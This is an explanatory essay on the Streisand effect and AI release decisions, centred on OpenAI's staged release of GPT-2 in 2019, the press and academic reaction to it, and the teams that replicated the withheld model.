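# The Streisand effect when AI developers withhold or redact results

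## What is the Streisand effect, and what would count as one in AI?

The Streisand effect occurs when an attempt to suppress information makes it more widely known than it would otherwise have been. The usual examples involve celebrities, companies and governments that go to court over something embarrassing and end up publicizing it. People have had the same worry about artificial intelligence since at least 2019, when OpenAI announced a text-writing program called GPT-2 and at first held back the full version for fear of misuse. Perhaps withholding a result also leads more people to hear of it, and some of them then try to copy it or guess the missing part, while a few try to steal it.

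### The photograph and the name

In 2002 Kenneth Adelman photographed the California coast from a helicopter. He put some 12,000 pictures on a public website so that anyone could follow erosion and building along the shore. Image 3850 showed the singer Barbra Streisand's clifftop house in Malibu. On 20 May 2003 she sued Adelman, his internet provider and the firm that sold prints from the site. She made five claims of $10 million each, according to Techdirt's *Twenty Years Ago Today* (2023).

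Streisand supposed in her complaint that thousands of people might already have downloaded the picture, Image 3850. According to Adelman's answer to the court, which Techdirt quotes, visitors had downloaded it six times in the three and a half months before she sued, out of 14,418 downloads from the site. Her own lawyers made two of those six. Streisand had also bought two of the three paper prints ordered, and the third went to a neighbour who was fighting her building plans.

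Then the newspapers picked up the lawsuit. Adelman told an interviewer, in Tacoma Daily Index's *Techie protects coastline via ambitious photography project* (2003), that over 100,000 hits came on the day the news broke. Jansen and Martin (2015), in *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire*, put the downloads at more than 420,000 within a month. (They date the suit to February 2003, which looks like a slip; February is when Adelman's site gained its download page.)

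These figures do not all measure the same thing. A hit is a request to a web server, and one visitor can cause many. Adelman also said that nine to fifteen people had looked at the photograph in some months before the suit, which is more than the six downloads. Techdirt's account reports those six downloads as six views. These differences matter little when the numbers range from six to several hundred thousand, but they could easily change the conclusion in a closer case.

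Streisand objected to her name appearing beside the house, a narrower complaint than the legend suggests. In her statement of June 2003, *Software Tycoon Uses Streisand's Name to Promote His Website*, she asked for "the same anonymity" that Adelman "provided to thousands of other owners". She had also tried to file the suit under seal, but her lawyers mishandled the filing. In December a judge dismissed the case as an effort to silence speech on a matter of public concern, according to *Court throws out Streisand's invasion of privacy lawsuit*, a report published at the time by the press-freedom group RCFP. He ordered her to pay Adelman's legal fees, and she eventually sent a cheque for $155,567.04.

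The name came later, from Mike Masnick, who founded the technology blog Techdirt. His January 2005 post *Since When Is It Illegal To Just Mention A Trademark Online?* was about a Florida beach resort whose lawyers had told a website of urinal photographs to stop using the resort's name. Masnick wondered how long lawyers would take to notice that repressing something online tends to show it to people who would never have seen it. "Let's call it the Streisand Effect," he wrote. The observation is ancient, and Jansen and Martin quote the Roman historian Tacitus, who wrote of books banned by Nero that people hunted for them while owning them was dangerous and forgot them once it was safe.

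### Backfire, failure, disgrace and secrecy

The definition requires that the information become more widely known *than it would otherwise have been*. *Exploring the Streisand Effect* (Will Bradshaw, 2020) uses this comparison to distinguish the effect from three things that people often call by the same name.

Suppression can fail without causing a Streisand effect, which requires that the attempt bring the material more attention than it would have had otherwise. In 2010 the United States government pressed internet companies to cut off WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, and activists responded by putting up hundreds of copies of the site. Jansen and Martin count this as a Streisand case, but they describe only a failed block and some bad publicity for those who tried it. That doesn't show that more people read the documents than would have otherwise. Bradshaw cares about the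 difference because a failed attempt only wastes some effort, whereas one that backfires leaves the censor worse off than doing nothing. A high risk of failure is therefore a reason to expect little from suppression, while a high risk of backfire is a reason not to attempt it.

Another is suppression that damages only the suppressor's reputation. In 2012 a Scottish council banned nine-year-old Martha Payne from photographing her school lunches for her blog, then lifted the ban after a national outcry. Jansen and Martin include her case as well, but they report that the blog had drawn three million hits in the two months before the ban. Bradshaw suspects that looking foolish hurt the council more than any extra readers the ban brought her. He seems right, since the blog was already popular.

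Bradshaw calls the remaining category counterproductive secrecy. A person or organisation draws interest to its own secret by being conspicuously secretive about it, without censoring anyone. His example is the National Security Agency, the American eavesdropping service, which many people try to hack because they know it has secrets. He thinks the phenomenon is real and close enough to the Streisand effect to discuss alongside it, but he sets it aside to write about censorship. Most of the AI cases fall into this category.

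### Why most AI cases are cases of secrecy

Streisand wanted Adelman to take down a photograph he had already published. When a developer builds a model and decides not to release it, nobody else has a copy, so the developer has nobody to sue or threaten and there is no court hearing for reporters to attend.

When a developer withholds its own work, part of what drives the original effect is missing. Bradshaw traces the effect to three causes: people enjoy a fight, they resent being told what they may not see, and they infer that a thing worth suppressing is worth having. A developer withholding its own work creates much less of a fight and no sympathetic victim, though outside researchers may still resent being shut out. The inference about value still applies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Information Hazards* (2011) that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea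 may conclude that the idea could be of great value. If a developer announces that it is withholding something, adversaries don't have to discover the concealment themselves.

Some writers doubt that this kind of secrecy risks a Streisand effect. Nonlinear, an organisation that starts charitable projects aimed at the long-term future, compiled summaries of writing on information hazards, meaning true information that could do harm if it spread. Corey Wood, who did the research, commented there that a Streisand effect is unlikely if the information "is controlled from the start", because then there is no censorship for anyone to be indignant about. That argument holds for a secret nobody has heard of, but it is much less persuasive when the owner has issued a press release about the secret, since indignation is only one of Bradshaw's three causes.

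One situation can turn into the other overnight. In 2009 the commodity trader Trafigura obtained a British court order that barred the press from reporting a parliamentary question about toxic waste and from mentioning the order itself. At first, the public did not know that anything was missing. Then *The Guardian* reported that it had been barred from covering a question in Parliament, without identifying the company, the subject or the questioner. By the next morning, Jansen and Martin write, Twitter users had found all the missing details. Trafigura was a censor, so this is a Streisand effect in the strict sense, but people started searching because they learned that information was missing.

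People use the Streisand label loosely enough to cover both kinds. One argument in Nonlinear's collection, for instance, applies it to researchers who keep quiet about their own ideas on catastrophic risks. An AI developer could also bring on the strict version, for example by sending legal notices to every site with a copy of its leaked model.

### What a developer can hold back

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text. What it has learned is stored in a very large collection of numbers called weights. People also call them parameters, especially when using their number to describe a model's size. Developers produce the weights by training the model. A program called the training code runs through an enormous quantity of text and gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts the text better. For a large model, this keeps many specialised chips busy for weeks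 or months, and the computing cost grows with the size of the model and the amount of text. The finished model costs far less to run than to train.

How hard a model is to copy depends on what its developer has withheld. Anyone with the weights can run the model immediately, and the developer cannot get them back. Someone with the code but not the weights must pay for the computing to train it. Someone with only the research paper must also write the code and gather the training text. Someone who has read only the announcement still knows that such a model can be built, which may be valuable to a team deciding whether to fund an attempt.

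| Choice | What the public learns | What outsiders can use |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | That the result exists, and how it works | The weights or the whole finding, at once |
| Staged release | That larger versions exist | Small versions first, larger ones over months, with a review between stages |
| Restricted access | That the model exists, and usually what it can do | Chosen organisations may use it, without getting its files |
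| Redaction | The finding, minus selected details | Whatever the remaining details allow |
| Announced withholding of the whole | That the result exists | Nothing |
| Silent withholding | Nothing | Nothing |

Staged release, restricted access and redaction are partial forms of announced withholding when the developer discloses them. Nonlinear's summaries list similar options for risky information in general: share it, hold it for now, share part of it, share it with some people, or avoid sharing it. They also suggest watching whether anyone else is about to find the same thing. The list leaves out whether to disclose that something is being withheld, which is the choice that matters most for the Streisand effect.

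### Compared with what, and noticed by whom?

Whether withholding a risky result spreads it more than otherwise depends on what you compare it with, since the developer could have released everything or said nothing. Suppose ten groups are able to reproduce a model, and two would do so within a year if they heard nothing about it. The developer announces the model but withholds it, and five groups reproduce it in that year. The announcement has backfired compared with saying nothing. But withholding the model has still limited access to it, because full release would have given it on the first day to all ten groups and to thousands of people who could never have trained it themselves.

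It is hard for announced withholding to do worse than full release in this sense, but the photograph shows how it can happen. Adelman had released Image 3850 in full, and almost nobody was interested in it. Visitors had made 14,418 downloads from his site of 12,000 pictures, an average of little more than one per picture. A flagship model from a large company will not be that obscure. A single awkward finding deep in a long technical paper might be, and visibly redacting the paragraph could draw attention to it.

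Almost any announcement draws more attention than silence, and an impressive model makes news even when its developer releases it freely. Attention to a withheld model is therefore weak evidence of a Streisand effect. The attention caused by withholding it is only the amount beyond what the model would have attracted on release.

It also matters who is paying attention. Bradshaw describes a diving company that sued the owners of a scuba forum over claims that its equipment was unsafe. The case never made the national news, but it spread throughout the scuba world, where the company's customers were. He concludes that when a limited community could do the harm, a scandal within that community is enough. For AI, the general public is the largest audience and probably the least dangerous, since most people who read about a withheld model could do nothing but talk about it. Replicators, who try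 to reproduce a withheld result for any reason, may number a few dozen teams, and newspaper readership figures can't be used to tell whether they have changed their plans. Attackers are people who want the result in order to do harm, or who break in to get it.

Attackers are the hardest to reason about because they differ so much in skill. Nonlinear's summaries mention the poisoning of capsules of Tylenol, an over-the-counter painkiller. Anyone could have done it for years, and several people did once the idea was in the news, though the coverage taught them no new technique. A withheld AI model is different because an unskilled attacker who learns of it still cannot build it and has to wait for someone else to do so. Well-meaning replicators therefore matter, since one competent team that reproduces a model and posts the weights gives it to everyone.

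This is why attention (how many people notice a result) and access (how many can use it) have to be counted separately. They were nearly the same for the photograph, since anyone who heard about it could see it with a click. With a model, getting from attention to access takes skill, training text and a great deal of computing, so a million people may read about it without any of them becoming able to run it.

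The timing of access also matters. Bradshaw notes that a censor may knowingly accept a burst of interest now to make the information harder to reach over the following years, and a developer might do the same. If announcing that a result is being withheld causes a copy to appear after one year instead of two, the developer has lost a year compared with staying silent but still gained a year compared with releasing the result.

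## Why did OpenAI hold back GPT-2, and how much attention did that bring?

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in a post titled *Better language models and their implications*. The post included a sample in which the model was given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued the story for several paragraphs in the style of a news report and invented a biologist from the University of La Paz who had found the animals' valley. OpenAI had trained the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, on eight million web pages. It declined to release that version, and reporters were still writing about the refusal when the model came out nine months later.

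### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes. In February it published a research paper, the smallest model and the code for generating text with it. It kept back the larger models, the training text and the training code. It said it did so because people might use large language models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It was concerned about misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, spam, and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money).

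| Date in 2019 | What OpenAI released | Models it still kept back |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | The paper, the text-generating code and the model with 117 million parameters | 345 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion |
| May | The 345-million model, sample outputs from all four sizes and part of the training text | 762 million and 1.5 billion, except from chosen partners |
| 20 August | The 762-million model, a technical report and a standard legal agreement for sharing models privately | 1.5 billion |
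| 5 November | The 1.5-billion model, with a program for detecting its output | None |

By August OpenAI was giving the sizes as 124, 355, 774 and 1,558 million parameters, though these were the same four models.

The February announcement contained no release schedule. OpenAI called its decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised only to discuss the matter publicly again in six months. Toby Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, observes that this looked at first like a "partial release". OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in an update in May. In November it wrote that it had "continued with our original staged release plan", which makes the plan sound older than it was. In February, reporters were describing a refusal with no end date, which made a better story than a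 delay.

OpenAI based each later step partly on the risk of harm and partly on what other people could already build. In May it judged that the 345-million-parameter model was much less open to misuse than the largest one, and that many others could by then train something similar. In August it reported that partners at Cornell University had shown readers articles that a person had picked from GPT-2's output. In one group 72 per cent judged them credible, against 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious, but it still released the third model. By November Cornell had given the largest model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next one down, and OpenAI thought the difference small enough to favour release. It had also seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane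 that the spread of similar models from other groups also contributed to the decision.

### What the staff wanted

Shevlane interviewed 42 members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021, including people who worked on the GPT-2 decision. A senior member of OpenAI, whom he calls Cameron, traced the worry to 2018, when staff were playing with early versions and asking whether they had made "deep fakes for text". Cameron remembered people telling him not to release the model before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year he generated fake news about Brexit and about the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and realised how good the model had become. He posted samples for his colleagues and noted how many attempts each had taken, so that nobody would think he had chosen only the best. This all happened inside the laboratory, before OpenAI had a public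 audience to impress, so it is good evidence that the fear was real.

The staff also wanted to set an example. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published. That same year, some of its staff and a group of academics had written a report on the malicious use of AI, in which they raised the question of whether researchers should delay some findings or never publish them. One of that report's authors told Shevlane that "talk is cheap" and that doing something is harder. Cameron described the GPT-2 decision as "a symbolic thing" as well as a precaution. He expected progress to speed up and thought researchers should change their publishing habits early, "when it will seem like a big joke", so that they would be ready by the time it mattered.

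In January 2019, Google researchers published a post about Transformer-XL, a design related to GPT-2's, and listed writing long, realistic articles among its exciting potential uses. Cameron and others at OpenAI read it and concluded that people would soon start discussing machine-written text whether or not OpenAI spoke up. They assumed Google would not try anything unusual with its release. Cameron summed up their reaction as "We should try and frame this."

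These are recollections, and people who defend a controversial decision for a year or two have time to improve their explanations. But someone doing that would probably have mentioned only the fear of misuse. The interviewees also admitted to symbolic motives and a wish to act before Google, which critics could use against them, so their account is easier to believe. The interviews are much weaker evidence about motives that nobody would volunteer, such as a wish to attract investors.

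The attention seems to have been partly intentional. OpenAI briefed a few journalists before the release, and Shevlane describes starting a debate as one of its main aims. Cameron expected the reaction to be unpleasant ("we weren't naive about how badly this would pan out") but later took some satisfaction in it, because it had made companies think twice about how they presented new models. Unlike Streisand, OpenAI wanted many people to think about the subject, while letting very few have the large version.

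If OpenAI meant to draw the attention, then only earlier or wider access to the large model could show that withholding it backfired. OpenAI wrote in February that some researchers could reproduce its results and make them public, but that it believed its strategy would limit how many chose to do so at first. The claim that the publicity encouraged copying contradicts that belief.

### The headlines and the charge of hype

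The story spread fast. On 15 February, the day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) already described wide discussion in the media and a mixture of "amazement and concern". *The Guardian* published "AI Can Write Just Like Me. Brace for the Robot Apocalypse", a headline that an opinion article in RubicOnline (2026) names as a favourite from the coverage. Slate also covered the model in February 2019.

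When OpenAI released the largest version in November, news coverage still focused on its earlier refusal to do so. The Next Web published *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) on 5 November, and The Verge published *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019) two days later. The trade press was calmer, as in Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). OpenAI's February post did not use the words "too dangerous". OpenAI had written about "concerns" and an experiment it was unsure of, and journalists shortened this to a phrase that people still repeat.

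Many academics who work on language disliked how OpenAI handled the release. On the first day, Howard reported their two main complaints: that the model was nothing special and the media shouldn't be covering it, and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to win publicity. Packt Hub, a technology news site, collected some of the tweets. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher, told OpenAI that its approach was the "opposite of open". She accused it of spreading fear and obstructing reproducibility while hyping work that other groups were also doing. Mark Riedl, another AI researcher, thought the work was good, but argued that withholding the model artificially inflated that impression and stopped anyone from checking it, while OpenAI got "to talk about saving the world".

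Another researcher, whom Shevlane quotes, joked that GPT-2 had beaten the previous best score on a set of Wikipedia articles by 0.8, "So it's dangerous now." The score is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, and GPT-2 had lowered the record from 18.3 to 17.48. That was one of the smaller gains in OpenAI's results. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to guess the last word of a passage, GPT-2 had cut perplexity from 99 to 8.6. But neither result measures whether invented news would fool a reader, which was what OpenAI said it was worried about.

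A blogger quoted in the thesis questioned what OpenAI could achieve by withholding work that was "straight down the middle" of mainstream research. If the work is ordinary, other people can do it too, so withholding it achieves little.

OpenAI's announcement described GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of its predecessor and acknowledged that others could reproduce it. OpenAI claimed only that withholding the model would mean fewer copies at first and more time for discussion. It also reported that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water or changed the subject without warning, and that even on familiar topics such as Brexit it produced a reasonable passage only about half the time. If OpenAI had cared only about publicity, it would have had little reason to mention any of this. On the other hand, it chose the published samples by hand, which it disclosed in a footnote, and it let journalists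 try the model before other scientists could.

The involvement of journalists seems to have annoyed people as much as the refusal did. One critic quoted by Shevlane thought that OpenAI was right to hold back the larger model but had explained itself in the wrong way to the wrong audience. The publicity worried researchers because many of them fear that if the public hears too much about breakthroughs and is then disappointed, funding will dry up, as it did in earlier slumps known as AI winters. They also noticed that in 2019 OpenAI was raising capital and moving away from being a non-profit.

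The decision had defenders. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that research could continue sustainably only if laboratories considered how people might misuse what they released. It said that fake text had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. This argument concerns whether the decision was correct. OpenAI could have been correct and also enjoyed the publicity, but critics tended to treat evidence that it enjoyed the publicity as evidence that the decision was wrong.

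### Why a warning sounds like a boast

Shevlane explains the hostility without appealing to anyone's motives. A laboratory that wants to release a model in stages has to warn of a specific risky ability and claim that it is new, since holding the model back achieves nothing if the ability is already widely available.

Novelty also earns scientific credit, which AI researchers fight over. Progress usually comes in small steps spread over many papers, so almost any claim to novelty is open to dispute. University researchers already complain that companies are better at marketing their papers and collect more citations than they deserve. When OpenAI announced that it had built something newly dangerous, these researchers took the announcement as a claim to novelty. Shevlane explains that a developer might seek credit for work that creates a risk because a novel and powerful capability is often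 enough to produce both.

If he is right, any warning from OpenAI would have sounded like self-praise, so the fact that this one did is poor evidence that OpenAI was seeking publicity. The critics would have to rest their case on what OpenAI could have done differently, such as telling researchers before reporters.

He also notices that OpenAI's warning was narrow because it had to be about something new. Large language models can sort, search and summarise text as well as write it, and a government could use those abilities for surveillance. OpenAI said little about that danger, and on such tasks GPT-2 was at best slightly better than BERT, which Google had already released. OpenAI concentrated on writing, where GPT-2 was clearly ahead, so whatever OpenAI intended, the warning drew attention to what the model did best.

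### Would GPT-2 have made news without the warning?

Riedl's complaint implies that GPT-2 would have seemed less impressive if OpenAI had simply released it. To test this, we would want to compare GPT-2 with a similar model from the same period whose developer published it without a warning, but none of the candidates is fully comparable.

Google released BERT, a 345-million-parameter model, for free in 2018, but it was much worse at writing than GPT-2 and gave reporters nothing like GPT-2's unicorn story to print. In August 2019 the chipmaker NVIDIA described a far larger model, Megatron-LM, and published its code but not its weights. The software company Salesforce released its 1.6-billion-parameter CTRL in September. By then, machine-written articles were no longer news. The row over GPT-2 had also influenced both companies. According to Cameron, NVIDIA withheld its weights to avoid bad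 publicity, and Salesforce accompanied CTRL with a long discussion of the ethics of releasing it. Because of that influence, the two models don't tell us much when we compare them with GPT-2.

The critics who said the refusal had inflated the attention gave no figures. Shevlane records how people reacted but does not count articles or searches. Four kinds of count might help, though each would measure something slightly different.

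| Measure | Whose attention it records | Difficulty with GPT-2 and its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | Reporters and their readers | OpenAI briefed journalists in advance, which brings coverage with or without a refusal |
| Search interest | Anyone curious enough to look | Bert is also a *Sesame Street* puppet, Ctrl is a key on the keyboard and Megatron is a toy robot |
| Stars on GitHub, the site where developers share code | Programmers who bookmark a project | Totals go on growing for years after the release |
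| Citations | Other researchers | Researchers cite the models they can use, so withholding may lower the count |

Citations are the measure most likely to mislead, because they mix attention with access. We would expect BERT to have more citations than GPT-2 because its developer released it to everybody and OpenAI did not, so we would learn little from that lead about which model more people had heard of. Stars would be more useful if we looked at when people gave them. A surge in February, when the public could download only the smallest GPT-2, would mean that programmers were marking a project they could not yet use in full. Still, giving a star takes one click, and few people who do so have the money or the intention to train a copy.

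A better comparison is between coverage of GPT-2 in February, when OpenAI withheld the full model, and in November, when it released it. The name and developer stayed the same, and the model changed only in size. If the refusal drove the coverage, we should see more articles in February. But the model was also new then, which alone would produce the same pattern. In November, headlines in The Verge and The Next Web both described the model by reference to the earlier refusal, although they could have led with what it did. Reporters were evidently interested in the refusal itself, but we can't tell from two headlines how many extra readers it brought.

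Facebook's poker program, Pluribus, is another example. Facebook's researchers withheld the program in July 2019, and *Technology Review* reported in its headline that they did so because it could ruin online poker. Shevlane describes similar decisions by other companies as quiet. In early 2020, for example, Google withheld the weights of a large language model with 2.6 billion parameters, and Microsoft withheld those of one with 17 billion. It would be worth knowing whether those models received less coverage than GPT-2, which was smaller than both.

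GPT-3 may be the most useful comparison. OpenAI's researchers posted a paper on the model, which had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, in May 2020, and did so "without fanfare", according to Shevlane. The public could not use GPT-3 either until OpenAI began selling access in June. The coverage in those few weeks would show how much interest a much stronger model from the same laboratory attracted without a warning or a briefing. It would not show whether the warning or the briefing had made the difference for GPT-2.

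Nobody cited above gives figures for the attention the refusal brought, so any estimate of mine would be a guess. The evidence supports only the conclusion that the refusal shaped the angle of the coverage and probably added to its volume.

### Looking back from 2024 and 2026

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, handled much of the public argument over GPT-2, including testimony to the United States Congress that June. He later moved to Anthropic, a rival developer. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, links to an essay in which Clark revisited the decision to hold back the model. Clark cited the traders' saying that the market can stay irrational longer than you can stay solvent, and argued that a person may be right about what is coming but still have little chance of getting the timing right. Willison added that by 2024 anyone could train a GPT-2-class model from scratch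 for about $20.

People brought up GPT-2 again in April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been OpenAI's research director in 2019. According to Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?*, he insisted then that the world needed to prepare for GPT-2. The article advised against dismissing his warnings about Mythos.

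Dnes.bg's *Защо компаниите, разработващи ИИ, искат да се страхувате от тях?*, a Bulgarian version of a BBC article, reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has called the fears about GPT-2 unfounded and accused Anthropic of marketing by fear. Riedl said much the same about OpenAI in 2019. Altman has a commercial reason to criticize a competitor, just as Amodei has one to want to be taken seriously. According to the article, Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably bring about the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

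Calling the fear of misuse "unfounded" goes further than OpenAI did in November 2019, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse and acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. In 2026, The Decoder attributed the lack of harm partly to the alternatives to GPT-2 that were already available. That explanation seems odd, because if equivalent models were circulating and little harm followed, that counts against the original fear, at least for a model that wrote as unreliably as GPT-2.

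People remember OpenAI's refusal to release the full GPT-2 better than they remember the details. On 8 April 2026, surprisetalk posted Slate's February 2019 article to the programmers' forum Hacker News as *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release* (2026). RubicOnline's account goes straight from the refusal in February 2019 to the full release that November. Neither the forum title nor that account mentions that anyone could download a small version of GPT-2 on the day OpenAI announced it.

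## Who copied GPT-2, and did the refusal to release it prompt them?

OpenAI had hoped that withholding the full GPT-2 would limit how many people copied it. Between late May and September 2019, five teams announced models at least as large as the withheld one. All five announcements came after the refusal, but also after OpenAI had published a paper explaining the design and samples showing how well the model worked. Those publications alone might have been enough to encourage an ambitious laboratory.

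| Copy | Announced in 2019 | Parameters in the largest version | Value of the computing | What anyone could download before OpenAI released the full GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover (University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI) | Late May | 1.5 billion | $25,000 | Training code and smaller models in May, the largest in September |
| Connor Leahy's copy | 6 June | 1.5 billion | About $43,000 | Code and two smaller models |
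| Megatron-LM (NVIDIA) | August | 8.3 billion | No figure | Training code |
| OpenGPT-2 (Brown University) | 22 August | 1.5 billion | About $50,000 for one training run | Everything, including the weights |
| CTRL (Salesforce) | September | 1.6 billion | No figure | Everything, including the weights |

### Grover, a copy built to write fake news

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) described Grover, a family of models that write news articles, in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*. The team began work in April, according to Shevlane, and published in late May. They copied GPT-2's architecture and range of sizes, but trained their models on 120 gigabytes of news from 5,000 sites. Grover could write an article to match a headline, publication, date and author chosen by the user, a kind of control GPT-2 didn't offer. The largest version took two weeks to train on 256 cores of Google's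 specialised chips, and preparing the text added about $10,000 to the cost.

Grover was arguably a better tool than GPT-2 for the misuse that worried OpenAI most. Zellers and colleagues paid online workers to rate articles for trustworthiness on a three-point scale. Propaganda written by people scored 2.19 on average, and Grover's rewrites scored 2.42. Zellers also told Shevlane that Grover needed fewer attempts than GPT-2 to produce a realistic article.

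The team built Grover as a defence against machine-written articles. After they adapted it to recognise its own output, it told such articles from human-written ones 92 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the best rival detector. They concluded that researchers need public access to strong generators to build strong detectors, and Zellers told Shevlane that not releasing them was the biggest danger. OpenAI was less confident about detection. In August it estimated that a detector in real use would need to be right at least 99.9 per cent of the time, because it would have to catch many fakes while accusing very few genuine writers.

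Although Zellers disagreed with OpenAI, he did not publish the largest generator at first, because some colleagues thought such models were dangerous and he did not want to "rub people the wrong way". When researchers emailed him to ask for it, he searched for their names on Google before sending it. He admitted that having a name that looked real, and perhaps a university address, probably helped people get the model, and an attacker could have arranged both.

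In a footnote, the Grover team thanked OpenAI for drawing attention to machine-written disinformation with its staged release policy. This suggests the policy helped to interest them, though the thanks may have been only a courtesy. One member, Hannah Rashkin, had already published on the language of fake news in 2017, so the team might well have taken up GPT-2's design without OpenAI's warning.

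### Connor Leahy and the "myth"

Leahy, then an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, gave the clearest testimony in this episode that the refusal attracted someone to copy GPT-2. He had admired OpenAI, but he told Shevlane that he saw the refusal as a big organisation hoarding information out of greed. He called himself a "curious hacker", meaning someone with technical skill who is drawn to whatever is off limits. He said OpenAI had "made GPT-2 a myth", something magical and scary. He thought this would discourage established researchers from copying it, but for him it made the project cooler and more likely to get attention.

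He did most of the work in April and May, on an old laptop in a university computer room. In his technical post, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. He had never used Google's chips or a model of this type before. He estimated that OpenAI's published code supplied about 80 per cent of what he needed, and he wrote the rest, which fed in the text and ran the training. The final run took about a week on computers that Google let him use free of charge. The $43,000 in the table is his estimate of the value of Google's computing for the whole project.

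On 6 June Leahy announced that he had replicated the largest GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. He had already released two smaller models, one of them slightly larger than the biggest OpenAI had released by then. His announcement spread well beyond AI research. Cryptocurrency enthusiasts wrote to him, and one complaint came from a Spanish website about pregnancy. Zellers shared the post and argued that it reflected badly on OpenAI's policy if even an undergraduate could reproduce the model.

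Leahy had emailed OpenAI as he published. By the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, its policy director, and some of the researchers who wrote the GPT-2 paper. Clark told him more about possible misuse than OpenAI had put in its announcement, including how Russia had spread disinformation on social media during its annexation of Crimea. Leahy came away more worried about the harms but still inclined to release.

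Leahy then spoke to Buck, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies how to build a superintelligent AI safely and whose work Leahy greatly admired. Buck did not think releasing GPT-2 would do much direct harm, but he argued that AI laboratories may one day build something truly dangerous and will need time to check it before they release it. Staged release was an early attempt to make such caution normal, and a researcher who ignored it, even for a fairly harmless model, would weaken a custom that could matter a great deal later. Leahy changed his mind at once. He did not want to become famous as the first person who refused to cooperate.

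Leahy announced on 13 June that he would not release the model. The same day, in a post titled *Addendum*, he disclosed that it was much worse than he had believed. He had let test material leak into the training text, which made his measurements unreliable, and had published samples from a half-trained version. OpenAI helped him test it properly. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, GPT-2 had lowered the record from 99 to 8.6. Leahy's copy scored 109.47, worse than the models GPT-2 had beaten. He doubted that its writing was even as dangerous as that of the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download, but he thought someone might use it as a head start on a stronger model.

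So when he announced his decision, he was giving up much less than he had thought a week earlier. He maintained that the model's quality did not affect his reasons and that releasing it would undercut his message. This is consistent with Buck's argument, which never depended on GPT-2 being dangerous.

Leahy told Shevlane that most people who had studied AI to undergraduate level could have done what he did. His own result counts against this, because his model was worse than GPT-2. He blamed differences in training code and settings, and OpenAI had withheld the code and many of the settings. But withholding them was not a lasting obstacle. Zellers thought Leahy had got nearly everything right, except that he used too little text and probably some poor settings, and that he could have done much better with another month and more money.

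### Three releases in August and September

NVIDIA designs graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most companies train AI models. Its August model, Megatron-LM, had more than five times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2. A model that size is too big for one machine, so the research was about splitting the training across many GPUs. NVIDIA published the code for doing this. Aaron Gokaslan, who was finishing his own copy of GPT-2, told Shevlane that with this code and enough money a high-school student could train a similar model. NVIDIA stood to gain if people did that, since they would have to buy or rent its chips.

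Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published their copy on 22 August, two days after OpenAI had released its second-largest model. *OpenGPT-2* says that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being difficult to replicate, and that they wanted to show that two students with no experience of language modelling could replicate it. They also wanted to let others build on the model, and the paper repeats the Grover team's argument that strong generators help to catch fake text.

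They succeeded where Leahy had failed largely because they came later. They adapted Grover's published code and kept most of its settings, so they did not have to guess what OpenAI had left out. According to Shevlane, their model scored slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 on most tests and better than the second-largest. They had written to GPT-2's researchers several times with technical questions but got no answer, and they did not approach the policy staff who had spoken to Leahy. OpenAI never tried to dissuade them, though it might not have succeeded.

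Published figures for the cost of OpenGPT-2 range from under $10,000 to $500,000 because they measure different things. The students' post first gave $500,000, the value of all the free computing they had used. They removed the number as misleading after a reader pointed out that "you can too" was true only of people with half a million dollars to spare. The $500,000 covered ten models, trained with different data and methods, which works out to the $50,000 they gave for one. Gokaslan guessed that somebody who trained only once, on cheaper and slower machines, and could wait more than a month would spend under $10,000. The students' first model was their best, but they learned this only by training the other nine. Leahy's experience suggests that a newcomer should probably budget for at least one failure, and so for rather more than Gokaslan's figure.

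The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a public catalogue of weaknesses in AI systems, lists the project as "model theft", although the students took only published material from OpenAI. AVID's *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023) concludes that a bad actor with enough skill and computing power could have done the same. That is true, but the two students had a sponsor, whereas a spammer would have had to pay for the computing.

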